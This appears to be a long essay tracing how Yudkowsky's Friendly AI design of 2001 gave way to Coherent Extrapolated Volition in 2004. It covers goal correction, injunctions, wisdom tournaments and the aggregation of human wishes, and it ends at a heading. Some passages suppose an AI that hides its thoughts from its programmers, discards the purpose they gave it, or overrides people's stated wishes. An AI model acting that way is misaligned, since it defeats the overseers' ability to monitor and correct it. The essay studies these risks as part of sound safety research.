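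An AI can treat a bug in its code as a person treats a typo, as an accident that came between the programmer's intention and the result. Someone who means to type "friendly" and sees "frq" on the screen will delete the "q". She might check whether the slip has improved the word, but unless she has a specific reason to think so, she restores what she intended. The AI can view a bit of memory flipped by radiation in the same way, or an entire architecture that does not do what its designer intended.

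Yudkowsky distinguished a perfect Friendly AI, which acts rightly even if one programmer is wrong about what is Friendly, from a "truly perfect" one, which acts rightly even if all of them are wrong. He imagined a later researcher writing *Creating Friendlier AI*, with a better design and a completely different philosophy. A truly perfect AI would recognise that people should have taken this approach and redesign itself to match. If its programmers decided that they should never have given it causal validity semantics, it would ideally remove that too.

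An AI that discovers an error this deep may go through what he called a philosophical crisis. It loses a large part of its basic philosophy at once, and a clear-thinking human would find no mistake in its reasoning. Besides the deliberate lie discussed above, the cause could be a prejudice that none of the programmers knew they had, or a problem that required shapers when the AI had only external reference semantics. The danger is that the AI will decide the programmers were so wrong about its purpose that it should find another one without them.

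Reassurance from the programmers would not help, so Yudkowsky relied on a rule of "derivative validity": "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." The AI got both its goals and its standards for judging goals from humans, so if it concluded that human moral thinking was worthless, it would lose its grounds for preferring any replacement. It could adopt a purpose from another source only if it could explain why that source was valid, which it could not do for a random fault in its code. In a wisdom tournament, the AI could also ask what would have happened if it had needed shapers before it had the concept.

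He admitted that the AI's human origin does not prove that it ought to serve a human purpose, and that this argument would not persuade just any intelligence. Following the rule back far enough also causes a problem. No valid moral causes existed shortly after the Big Bang, so any that exist now must ultimately have come from something that was not valid. He replied that if the rule abolishes all values, it also abolishes the value of following the rule. He was "still slightly shaky on this part", which was reasonable, because his reply shows that the rule must have a limit but not where that limit is.

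### Cleaning up the programmers' morality

At this stage, the AI's shapers still come mainly from the few people who built it. Yudkowsky expected renormalization to remove the ones those people would be ashamed of. In renormalization, the AI uses its whole set of shapers to judge each shaper and the history that produced it, then rewrites itself accordingly. If someone had slipped the surname rule into the code, for instance, the AI would find no support for it among its other shapers and would delete it as arbitrary.

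The AI would use its morality to check its morality. Yudkowsky accepted that this was circular but distinguished it from circular logic, in which a statement supports itself. In his design, no single principle could support itself. Stability would come from a set of deep principles that support one another and look more like principles of reasoning than moral commandments. He wanted the AI to distrust any moral statement that seemed able to prove itself.

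Yudkowsky would have preferred an objective morality, by which he meant facts that could convince any intelligence to pursue a particular goal, even one that had wanted nothing until then. He described this as a meaning of life someone could explain to a rock, and thought it probably did not exist. Human philosophers manage without it by correcting themselves with whatever standards they have at the time. He concluded that an AI with the structure he had described and enough moral content could handle any moral problem a human could. He had reached this view only recently, in April 2001, and called it very tentative.

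Renormalization also had to remove whatever was peculiar to the programmers. Yudkowsky divided a person into three layers: the complex traits that nearly all human beings share, the abilities and strengths of emotion that vary along a bell curve, and the beliefs, memories and ideas that make up a personality. An AI would be independent of its programmers if its final morality rested on the first two layers and used nothing from the programmers' personalities.

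Yudkowsky proposed to find this common ground by overlaying everyone's preferences. He pictured each person's preference on a matter as a cloud of outcomes, some more satisfying than others. For a preference rooted in shared human traits, the combined cloud for all humanity should be only slightly larger than one person's and have a clear centre. Selfish preferences would mostly cancel out because each favours a different person, while altruistic ones would reinforce each other.

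Yudkowsky did not want the AI to settle every disagreement by meeting halfway. If one child claims a whole candy bar and another suggests sharing it equally, meeting halfway would give the first child three quarters, which is not fair. If 95 per cent of humanity agrees that half each is fair, he argued, the 5 per cent who each want everything should not change the answer. He called the result "normative altruism", meaning altruism as it would be without errors of reasoning.

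### From a Friendly AI to the Friendly AI

If the design works, the programmers' only real decision is whether the AI will be Friendly. Any competent team that decides on Friendliness will produce "not a Friendly AI, but the Friendly AI". The team has to supply some correct moral content at the start, much as a seed AI needs some working code before it can improve the rest. It also has to give the AI an explicit preference for answers that do not depend on who the programmers were. Yudkowsky thought that if two people with this preference each taught an AI, they would "quite probably" end up with identical AIs.

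He did not insist on a unique answer. Failing that, the result would be "sufficiently" convergent if it met three requirements:

1. It must be at least as definite as the moral intuitions that people already share. He guessed that at least 95 per cent of people would call it unFriendly to exterminate humanity in order to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.
2. It must be at least as good as anything that a living human could come up with, or a human mind running on a computer that had improved itself to superintelligence. If it is not obviously that good, any extra risk must be small compared with the risk of a catastrophe from another source, such as nanotechnological weapons.
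3. Whatever differences remain must be so small, or so unpredictable, that no individual stands to gain or lose much from them compared with what everybody gains.

Someone who considers morality purely subjective may doubt that supergoals would converge. Yudkowsky replied that even a committed relativist philosopher forms moral opinions using testable beliefs, traits that all humans share, and methods of reasoning that can be better or worse. If all of these improved as far as possible, he thought it reasonable to hope that the resulting opinions would be much closer together. He added that relativists who publicly attack Friendliness as arbitrary are appealing to their audience's dislike of arbitrariness, so he only has to show that Friendliness is not arbitrary by the audience's standards. He conceded that this does not refute relativists who keep their opinion to themselves.

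The reply gives a good reason to expect less disagreement, but it falls well short of showing that every competent team would build the same AI. Nearly everyone can reject exterminating humanity and still disagree about almost everything else a superintelligence might do.

### Does removing error produce agreement?

Yudkowsky designed the dispute between Dexters and Sinisters so that accident figures would settle it. He said he had to invent a planet because he could think of no interesting real issue that people had argued entirely in factual terms. If driving on the right caused fewer deaths overall but killed more children, a Dexter who gave every life the same weight and a Sinister who put children first could agree on all the facts and still disagree about which side to drive on. Examining the causes of their priorities might show that one of them is rationalising, but it might also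 show that neither is.

Factual beliefs tend to converge because false ones lead to failed predictions, as when an AI wrongly believes a stove is cool. Once a moral principle no longer depends on any factual mistake, the AI can reject it only on the basis of other principles, so the result may depend on which principles it started with. One programmer might regard disgust as a prejudice that people should overcome, while another might regard clever arguments against disgust as rationalisations. An AI that starts with the first programmer's shapers may discard disgust, while one that starts with the second's may discard the arguments, and each can then review its own history without finding anything to correct.

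If moral views do not converge, it matters a great deal that the AI starts from a few programmers' minds. Yudkowsky's design had some protection against this. Most programmers would object to imposing their personal views, so the AI would inherit a reason to look beyond them. He doubted that anything important would depend on individual personality, and if something did, he would settle it by a majority vote of idealised humanity or, if necessary, of humanity as it is. Such a vote would greatly reduce the programmers' influence. But the AI would first have to choose a method for idealising people and adding up their preferences, and the shapers it had at that point would affect its choice.

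Whether selfish preferences cancel out could depend on how the AI combines people's preferences. If it compares what people want for themselves, John Doe's preference for John Doe doesn't strengthen Sally Smith's preference for Sally Smith. But if it compares general rules, the two may agree completely that everyone should be free to put themselves first.

### Several endpoints

Yudkowsky considered a selfish rule of this kind in 2004. He supposed that only 20 per cent of people were nice, or would become nice after extrapolation. The other 80 per cent might then vote to let anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. Their selfishness would not cancel out, because the rule would not harm any of them. He intuitively believed that most people do wish to be better, but he called that intuition worthless as evidence. He described the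 bad outcome as "a real possibility" under CEV.

By 2004, Yudkowsky also thought it "quite unlikely" that people could discover a grand unifying theory of what they should care about. In his view, they would have to reach an answer by making decisions. He had already believed in 2001 that objective morality probably did not exist. His view of human morality had changed, though, and he no longer relied on self-correction to bring every competent team to the same result.

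CEV keeps renormalization, meaning that the first process the programmers start can rewrite or replace itself. But Yudkowsky now accepted that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different endpoints, each self-consistent and best by its own standard, or might all lead to essentially the same place. A CEV could survey the possibilities and see whether one clearly stood out. If none did, he was content with any of them, as long as humanity ended up in "a Nice Place to Live". He wrote that his younger self "didn't get the theory right on his first try, not even close", although he could see the foundations of the new model in the old one.

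Yudkowsky accepted that the programmers' choice of starting point might have a huge effect on the future of humankind, even if they were nice people who based the AI on everyone. Under the 2001 theory, a programmer who built the AI competently could expect it to correct for the effect of her, rather than someone else, having built it. If the AI could settle at any of several stable endpoints, she cannot count on this, because it would then judge her choice by the standards that choice had produced.

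## How the author's picture of the AI changed between 2001 and 2004

The 2001 design required an AI that could understand a moral criticism of itself and act on it. Yudkowsky described such an AI as a mind with a will of its own, and he told its builders to make "minds, not tools". By 2004 he was describing a process that steers the future towards a target that its builders have to specify correctly. Shapers, anchors, causal validity semantics, the goal system, unity of will, injunctions and wisdom tournaments belong to the earlier picture.

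### The AI as a mind that shares its makers' aims

A cleanly causal goal system contains only supergoals, beliefs and decisions, and Friendliness is its only supergoal. The AI values everything else it does, including improving itself, only because it believes this leads to Friendliness, so Friendliness never has to overrule a rival goal.

Programmers might want a young AI to improve itself first and help the people around it later. They could make self-improvement a second supergoal with a greater weight, but Yudkowsky called this an incorrect hack. He thought they should instead give the AI their reason for wanting this, which is that a more capable Friendly AI would do people more good. Giving an AI a goal without the reason behind it is dangerous. Someone who wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis also wants people to be alive to read it, but an AI with the proof as its only supergoal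 might turn the whole solar system into computing hardware.

Unity of will is agreement between the programmers and the AI about what the AI should be like. Yudkowsky thought it necessary because a seed AI would eventually remove any feature it saw no use for. If someone replaced its fast sorting routine with a slow one, it would restore the fast one, or reinvent it if its memory of the routine had also been erased. He wanted safeguards to be equally hard to lose, so they had to be ones the AI would have invented for itself. This seemed possible if the programmers and the AI both thought about the AI in the third person. A Friendly AI that had to judge a similar but new and untested AI would recommend safeguards for it. Because it had no selfish reason to exempt itself, it should recommend them for itself too, even if they slightly hampered a Friendly AI, as long as they greatly hampered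 one that had gone wrong.

An injunction is a planning rule that the AI follows even when it reasons that breaking the rule would be better in a particular case. People follow one when they leave early for the airport, wasting half an hour on most trips to avoid missing a flight on a few. An ethical injunction allows no exceptions, because the AI is more likely to break it by mistake than with good reason. Yudkowsky's main example was a rule that the AI must never hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers.

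Suppose, for example, that 100 of 10,000 possible future versions of the AI have gone wrong, and that 50 of those decide to hide something. Suppose also that 10 of the 9,900 sound versions decide to do the same for a good reason, such as a mistake the programmers are about to make. Then 50 of the 60 versions that decide to hide something, or 83 per cent, have gone wrong. A faulty version may find its reasons as convincing as a sound one does, but the present AI can work out these odds in advance. It can therefore agree now to a safeguard that its later self cannot defeat, such as a readable record of its thoughts in storage it cannot alter.

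Yudkowsky accepted that this rule should lapse once the AI was far more intelligent than people. But a young AI that thinks it has reached that stage has probably gone wrong. He suggested letting the AI ignore the rule once it had superhuman intelligence "plus a healthy margin of error". He thought this was probably safe because an AI, unlike a person, would not be tempted to overrate itself when a rule became inconvenient.

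In a wisdom tournament, the AI works out how it would have behaved with certain faults, then looks for general habits of thought that would have protected it. The faults could include unreliable hardware, false moral teaching, tempting arguments that the end justifies the means, and an instinct to kill. A habit counts only if the AI could plausibly have had it before it knew the answer. Yudkowsky thought it "vastly unsafe" to run a corrupted version of the AI directly. He preferred a "shadowself" that could not see the AI's thoughts, although the AI could see the shadowself's. One layer of protection should handle problems twice as bad as expected, and a second should handle those ten times as bad. If the first layer ever failed, the AI should give up tournaments, perhaps for good.

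All of this assumes an AI that comes to understand the reason for a rule and adopts the rule as its own. Yudkowsky did not expect it to resemble a person in other respects. According to the Alignment Forum summary of *Creating Friendly AI*, he argued at length that an AI need not be selfish, seek pleasure or strike back when attacked.

### Still confident in June 2002

Yudkowsky still held this view on 23 June 2002, in the SL4 message with the imaginary programmer and the AI called Aileen. A correspondent had asked him what he still needed to know to build an AI that would reach a good morality whatever its programmers believed at first. He replied that the 2001 design was the solution. With appropriate content, the AI should understand the wish that it be the best AI any team could have made, and follow the full intent of that wish. Causal validity semantics would let a badly built AI tell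 its makers how they should have built it.

A hard case in the conversation with Aileen shows how much moral judgement Yudkowsky expected of her. She asks what she should do if every human who became more intelligent also became selfish, and all of them agreed that future people had no value. The programmer says, very tentatively, that she should defy them. He adds that she should at least respect all six billion living people equally, and asks her to check her conclusions with a programmer.

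In the same message, Yudkowsky wrote that programmers could test a copy of the AI on dedicated, secure hardware until it failed, then teach the original how to avoid that failure. This was bolder than his advice about wisdom tournaments a year earlier. He had been tentatively confident in the design since he invented causal validity semantics in 2000, and he thought two years "a fairly good track record". He most wanted readers of the 2001 document to conclude "I now know how to build a Friendly AI", provided that conclusion was correct.

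### What an optimization process is

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) traced his change of mind to a single idea. In 2002 he was writing about how natural selection produced human intelligence, and he thought of the two as opposites, one blind and the other able to look ahead. He was also still using the human mind as his starting point. When a reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether he was keeping too close to it, Yudkowsky answered that people could not build a completely alien mind because they would not understand it well enough.

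An unfinished science-fiction story gave him a third case to compare, a physical effect with no mind behind it that forced a particular outcome. If C had to happen, so did B, which led to C, and A, which led to B. Human intelligence, natural selection and this imaginary effect all make a few outcomes likely out of a vast number of possible ones. He defined an optimization process as one that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". For example, an aircraft designer reliably produces one of the few arrangements of metal that fly, out of countless possible arrangements.

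An AI of this kind needs a model that predicts the outcomes of its possible actions and a utility function that scores those outcomes. It takes the action with the highest expected score, whatever utility function the programmers supply.

Yudkowsky came to think that the word "goal" had misled him, because it suggests an agent that wants something. This makes it seem reasonable to talk about the wisdom to choose between goals, or about an AI realising that its goals aren't what its programmers meant. Neither idea makes sense for the effect in his story. If the effect makes C happen, it does so whether or not anyone really wanted C.

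The 2001 design relied on the AI to realise that people had meant something better than what they said. People might trust a mind to do this, but an optimization process will try to work out what they meant only if its target includes doing so, and the programmers have to specify how. They might still succeed, since a utility function can refer to people's real wishes, as the robot's does in the off-switch game. But any judgement the AI needs for the task has to come from what the programmers build.

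The 2001 design's cleanly causal goal system already had beliefs that predicted outcomes and a supergoal that ranked them, much like the model and the utility function in the 2004 picture. The biggest change was in how far Yudkowsky relied on the AI's own moral understanding to make up for a badly chosen target.

A reader called Roko objected in the comments on *My Naturalistic Awakening* that minds need not be maximisers of this kind. He had seen no evidence that minds turn into maximisers as they modify themselves, and thought simple mathematics was a poor reason to build one. His example was a program that alternates between states A and B for ever. If the program preferred A to B, it would do better to stay at A. Another reader replied that the program could be maximising a utility function that gives 1 to the alternating sequence and 0 to everything else. Roko answered that if utility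 functions can score whole histories, every agent trivially maximises something.

Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not expected-utility maximisers, and that some aims, such as preserving people's self-determination, are hard to express in those terms. Roko was right that the label "expected-utility maximiser" is useless for prediction if it fits every possible behaviour. But the lesson for a designer holds even if some minds are not maximisers, because an AI might still lack any good sense that its programmers failed to build in.

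### A target that survives every rewrite

Yudkowsky opened the 2004 paper with a warning about terminology. He still wrote "Artificial Intelligence" and "superintelligence", but he thought "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. He set three tasks for a project, the first of which was to keep the goal stable by maintaining "a well-specified abstract invariant". The invariant is the target that the system steers towards, which must stay the same even though any line of the system's code may change.

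He also listed easier projects, all of which would wipe out humanity:

1. Programmers combine techniques that happen to work, without necessarily knowing why, until the system can improve itself.
2. They build a system that changes itself by a process involving chance, such as directed evolution, and has no fixed target.
3. They find a way to preserve the target with a probability close to 100 per cent, but they choose one that does not do what they think it does.
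4. They make up for a lack of understanding with more computing power, which he thought was no help at all in building a Friendly AI.

The probability has to be close to 100 per cent because a seed AI may rewrite itself many times. If each rewrite has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving the target, and nothing repairs the failures, the target has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rewrites (0.999^1000).

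In 2001, Yudkowsky relied on a mature AI to find and correct small faults that the programmers had accidentally introduced into its goal system. He wrote that a single contradiction can ruin a mathematical system, whereas a general intelligence can notice the problem and think about it. Self-correction would improve the odds of success as long as the faults didn't damage whatever the AI used to recognise faults. A designer who requires an invariant tries to prevent that damage.

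CEV complicates the idea of an invariant because the first process may replace itself with something quite different. Yudkowsky did not explain in 2004 how the two fit together. The most natural reading is that the target must hold until the process has worked out what humankind would want in its place. A replacement chosen in that way would fulfil the target, unlike one caused by a programming error.

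### New names for known mathematics

In 2004 Yudkowsky restated his original problem in standard terms, as the search for a correctable utility function. When he was younger, he knew the mathematics but not the standard terms, so he "made up silly names".

The 2001 document largely supports this. In standard terms, the AI that would not give up G3 was protecting a constant utility function, and the sums about the commuter's car keys are expected utility calculations, although Yudkowsky called the result "desirability". He did have less regard for mathematics then. In a 2001 passage on subgoals he mentioned that he usually distrusted it, whereas in 2004 he warned that the technical side of Friendly AI required "actual math".

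The standard terms may also have made a gap easier to see, since expected utility theory describes how to act on a utility function but not how to find a better one. When Yudkowsky wrote about a Friendly will, it seemed natural that the will would improve.

### Why he did not want a god

In 2001 Yudkowsky hoped for an AI whose philosophy people would be more inclined to trust than its programmers' philosophy. Once it had shown in wisdom tournaments that it could handle moral problems with more sophistication than humans, people could trust it to act for them.

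By 2004 Yudkowsky thought one advantage of CEV was that humanity would never hand over its destiny to "an external god, even a humane external god", which would decide moral questions using its own wisdom. CEV would instead act on a prediction of what people themselves would decide. It would have no moral authority, so anyone who disagreed with it would have no obligation to change their mind.

He worried that people who did defer to the machine might stop working out their own philosophies and start asking it what they really wanted. The machine was meant to predict how people would answer such questions by their own methods, so it would have no answer to give them if their only method was to ask the machine. For this reason he guessed that CEV should not argue with people or even display its reasoning, and he wrote that they needed a machine that would "shut up and help".

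Samantha Atkins objected that the help would still be an alien gift, and asked why humanity should not improve itself instead. Yudkowsky replied that the programmers and their donors were human and intended the help, so humanity would be solving its own problem indirectly. CEV would give people time to grow up, and he did not expect them to live under it forever.

This answers the worry about moral authority better than the worry about power. The machine could still change everyone's life without asking anyone directly, and Yudkowsky wrote that such a process could tear a god apart "like tinfoil". He kept the god as a fallback, which he called "Applied Theology", in case extrapolating people's wishes did not work, since it would be better than everyone being dead.

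### How reliable the 2008 account is

Yudkowsky published *My Naturalistic Awakening* on 25 September 2008, at least four years after the events it describes. He warned in it that he could hardly bear to read his old writing, that people who had been there had already corrected him once, and that he was unsure of the order of events or even the year. One reader thought most of the events had happened about a year earlier than he said.

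Five days later he published *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), about realising that he had avoided changing his plans for six years and had to admit, "I don't know how to do this yet." A commenter dated this realisation to late 2002 and quoted a text by Yudkowsky from 9 December 2002, but could not tell which came first. In that text, Yudkowsky offers his ideas on enhancing human intelligence to anyone who will spend at least $100 million a year on the work, and explains that he specialised in AI because nobody was giving enough attention to the alternative. The text does not show whether his view of the 2001 design had changed.

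The dated documents are consistent with a change after June 2002. That month, Yudkowsky wanted his readers to conclude that they knew how to build a Friendly AI. In May 2004, he wrote that the technical challenge might be too hard and that he might scrap CEV the following year. The new term was also in use by then. The only evidence that a short story caused the change is his own recollection.

Another of Yudkowsky's memories fits the record less well. In 2008 he recalled that in 2001 he had recommended Friendly AI just to be sure, and was unsure whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips. The first part matches the cautious engineering assumptions of 2001. But the 2001 document also describes an AI that destroys humanity for the sake of the Riemann hypothesis. He did not call this impossible, but said it would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" on the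 part of its builders. By 2004 he expected the same kind of disaster from brilliant, well-intentioned university researchers. He seems to have changed his mind mainly about how easily it could happen.

In 2004 Yudkowsky saw the foundations of CEV in his earlier work, but in posts from 2008 he described a sudden break and called his former self stupid. Much of his embarrassment was about a goal system he had designed in 1997, when he still believed that intelligence would bring morality with it. By 2008 he realized that this system would have filled the reachable universe with general-purpose tools, including computers with no programs to run. The 2008 posts are therefore weak evidence that he had rejected any particular mechanism from 2001.

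### What became of each part

The table compares the 2001 design with the paper of 2004, which leaves out the technical side of Friendly AI.

| Part of the 2001 design | Treatment in 2004 |
|---|---|
| Invented names for standard mathematics | Expressly rejected |
| "Artificial Intelligence" as the name for the system | Expressly rejected as misleading, though still used |
| A goal that stays correctable as the system rewrites itself | Kept as an aim |
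| A young AI that stops and asks when unsure | Kept |
| Testing before trust | Kept as a general rule |
| Cleanly causal goal system | Not discussed |
| Unity of will | Not discussed |
| Injunctions | Not discussed |
| Wisdom tournaments | Not discussed |
| Shapers, anchors and causal validity semantics | Not discussed by name |

Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that if people's predicted wishes are too chaotic to interpret, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. He also wanted programmers to trust nothing, including moral principles, until they had seen it work better than they did. Before setting the AI irrevocably in motion, the programmers would have to verify that it was significantly better than they were at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. Wisdom tournaments could contribute to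 that check, but he did not mention them.

In 2004, Yudkowsky still thought of the system as intelligent. He spoke of teaching a generally intelligent AI to extrapolate people's wishes, and thought it was hopeless to write an ordinary program to do this.

Yudkowsky also kept the idea behind the cleanly causal goal system. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, the AI researcher Shane Legg argued that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things and finish after someone else had built the first powerful AI. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness and AI design could not be separated. He wrote of "Do the right thing" that "it is the AI", not a module. In 2001 he had likewise opposed adding Friendliness to a finished system as a set of restraints. But according to the Alignment Forum summary, he expected at that time that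 the Friendly parts would take little effort compared with creating an AI.

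## How the 2004 proposal works

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper distinguishes a person's decision from their volition. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and knows that one of two boxes contains one. He guesses and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Box A is Fred's decision, while his volition is box B, which he would choose if he were not mistaken. CEV is supposed to act on people's volitions, even where these differ from what they ask for.

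Yudkowsky gave four explanations of why handing over box A does not help Fred. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it. He will look back and wish he had chosen B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and asked for A only because he guessed the diamond was there. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B. All four explanations favour box B, but they can conflict when a choice changes the person who makes it. Years later, in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post about the philosophy behind the proposal, Yudkowsky wrote that if he became a heroin addict he would think heroin a great idea, but he did not want an AI to treat that future craving as a reason to give him heroin. The addict would be neither disappointed nor sorry, so volition has to mean more than being satisfied afterwards.

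Someone who knows Fred's volition still has to decide what to do about it. She could advise him to ask for B, let him look inside both boxes, hand him B, or quietly move the diamond into A. She could also let him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

Yudkowsky thought that people should not extrapolate a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict too unreliably and have evolved too strong a tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". If a friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his answer. But Yudkowsky did not apply this rule to a superintelligence. If a genie warned Fred that his wish was dangerous and then granted it because he angrily insisted, Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between that and shooting him. An AI running CEV could therefore act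 against a person's stated wishes even after hearing them. This makes sense only if the AI predicts much better than people do and does not share their urge to interfere.

### From a mind to a prediction

The AI starts with information about the people alive at the time, all of whom count, partly for fairness. It might have a complete readout of each brain or only an approximate model of each mind. It combines this with facts that people do not know, such as where the diamond is, and runs a process that predicts what they would want. Yudkowsky called such a process a dynamic. He warned that calling something a volition-extrapolating dynamic does not make it one. For example, someone could give that name to a program that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and reads his wishes from the waving of its leaves.

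When a reader asked how to extrapolate what people would think, Yudkowsky described a set of upgrades to each mind. The AI would estimate what a person would think if new knowledge were inserted into their mind, if they spent a year thinking, or if they had fifty more years to grow up. It would not have to work through every detail, but the programmers would have to define the upgrades precisely enough for their result to be a question of fact that the AI could answer from evidence.

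Yudkowsky's later comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* describes the simplest case, in which a man is about to drink a glass of bleach that he believes is water. The AI builds a model of his decisions, which correctly predicts that he will drink the bleach. The AI then separates his values from his beliefs about the world, replaces those beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. This time the model predicts that he would choose water. He admitted that an accurate model of a human being would be very messy, and that getting consistent wishes out of it would take more than replacing a few beliefs.

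### Four changes to a person

The definition of CEV lists four ways in which the predicted people differ from the real ones. The first is that they "knew more", as in Fred's case. The second is that they "thought faster", which Yudkowsky also used to mean thinking better, including what a person would think with more neurons. He imagined someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week's thought, she would find and prefer a simple method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear.

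For the third change, the AI models people as "more the people we wished we were", altering their character as well as their knowledge. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts other people and somebody has to stop him. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, even after he learned that no such beings exist. When it reduces the hatred in its model, the modelled Fred rejects the killing and is horrified that he ever wanted it. Yudkowsky therefore excluded the killing from Fred's volition.

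He added that he would not kill Steve for Fred in any case, because a private citizen need not help people in ways that conflict with his own ethics. He was asking only whether the killing would count as helping Fred.

The AI reaches this result by using Fred's opinion of hatred, so it does not need its own. Yudkowsky distinguished "human", meaning what people are, from "humane", meaning what they wish they were because they are human. The example works because Fred's ideals are better than his impulses. If he were ashamed of his mercy and wished he could hate his enemies properly, the same step would remove the mercy. The other three changes could still save Steve, since Fred might give up this ideal if he knew more, thought longer or lived among different people, but the definition does not guarantee that he would.

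The fourth condition is that people "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky wanted the AI to predict how people would develop while influencing one another, not what each would become after making every decision alone in a padded cell. He hoped that some of these influences make people nicer. The AI could also leave out influences that people would not want included. For instance, it need not search for the most appealing trash-talk television programme and work out how watching it would affect everybody. Yudkowsky thought predicting real-world social interaction was probably intractable, but no more so than predicting one person's volition.

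### How the procedure applies to itself

Two further clauses let people's wishes govern the extrapolation itself. The AI should extrapolate as people would wish it to, counting only the desires and traits they would want counted. So before it predicts what kind of AI Fred would want, it has to answer Yudkowsky's question, "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?" The AI should also interpret the result as people would wish. Yudkowsky said this clause stood for the system's power to rewrite or replace itself, the renormalization he had already wanted in 2001.

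Such a procedure can easily become circular. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the made-up word "flongy". Nobody can find out what definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier, because answering requires a definition to start with. But the AI can predict what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster. It can then predict what definition that wiser version of you would choose, and continue until the answer stops changing. At each step it has to keep track of how far the predicted version of you has moved from the person you are now.

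The programmers therefore have to supply the first meanings of "knew more" and "thought faster" themselves. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account by Yudkowsky, concedes that even such terms seem complicated and dependent on values, although they looked like the least controversial parts of the definition. There are many true facts, and what a person comes to want may depend on the order in which they learn them, or on whether they learn them in gruesome detail.

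### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far the AI can trust an extrapolated wish. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

- **Spread** measures how unpredictable the wish is. You might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, because the outcome depends on quantum randomness, on facts the AI doesn't have, or on a calculation that is too hard to do.
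- **Muddle** measures self-contradiction. If you got a banana tomorrow you would not want it, and if you didn't get one you would complain that you wanted a banana.
- **Distance** measures how hard it would be to explain the wish to you as you are now, and how firm the steps were that led to it. At a short distance you would readily agree. At a medium distance you would need long education and argument, after which the wish would seem obvious. At a long distance you would find it blankly incomprehensible.

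Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance. His wish not to kill Steve is at a medium distance, although Yudkowsky suspected that people who routinely modified their own minds would call it short. Fred would be muddled about the boxes if he refused to consider that the diamond might be in B, refused to discuss what should happen if it was, and was still indignant when he found A empty.

The same person can have a clear volition about one question and hardly any about another. Yudkowsky made Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and supposed that the AI tries to work out what code he would write for a Friendly AI. Fred would need years of education first. Depending on chance events along the way, he would probably write different programs, and he might not recognise any of his future selves, so both spread and distance are enormous. Yet he would not want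 anyone to build an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips, even though he does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

A person's wish to become better can also increase or reduce spread. Someone who can't decide what kind of person to be may be unpredictable on many other matters. But someone torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might, if she were nicer, predictably move to Australia.

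### When many people's wishes count as one

The AI acts on wishes that show coherence, which Yudkowsky defined as strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions. Those volitions must have little spread or muddle on the matter and must not face strong disagreement. Coherence rises as more people actively agree, and as they hold their view with stronger feeling or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people actively disagree, though less so if the opponents are muddled.

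This differs from a majority vote. In Yudkowsky's example, 10 per cent of humanity with a strong, clear preference might counter 60 per cent with a minor, muddled one. He gave no formula, but one way to illustrate the idea is to multiply each group's share of the population by the strength of its preference on a scale from 0 to 1. If the majority's strength is 0.1 and the minority's is 0.9, the majority scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and the minority scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The minority can then stop what the majority wants, but it doesn't follow that the AI should carry out a plan of the minority's own, because a lead of 0.03 is hardly strong agreement among many people. If the majority's strength rose to 0.2, its score would be 0.12, but the minority's strong disagreement might still prevent coherence.

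Yudkowsky called whatever the AI does because of coherent wishes "influence". Preventing a narrow range of possible futures takes less influence than bringing one about. If there were a thousand equally likely futures, ruling out one would leave 999 open, whereas bringing one about would rule out the other 999. He therefore wanted the AI to need much less agreement for a "no" than for a "yes". He also wanted spread, muddle and distance to weaken a "yes" much faster than a "no".

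Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's far-future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky thought this was probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. The rule lets the AI act on a warning even when it cannot explain the warning. It protects people less as the range of forbidden things widens, because an AI that prevents a great many things also steers people towards whatever is left.

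Letting strength count as well as numbers helps minorities with strong moral views. Arbital gives the example of cruelty to animals. Most of humanity would gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. But spiteful wishes can also be strong. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to a bargaining scheme that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed for combining people's wishes. If the bargaining fails, the scheme makes a randomly chosen person dictator.

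Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, that the rest would create a heaven, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 to each ordinary person, a dictator chosen at random is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The spiteful 1 per cent can therefore demand all the world's resources in return for doing no harm, and the others do better by agreeing. Yudkowsky thought this more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from a random dictator. The 2004 paper did not propose this scheme, but it left open how the AI should measure and combine the strengths of people's wishes, and any method for doing so has to deal with the same problem.

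### A first process that can replace itself

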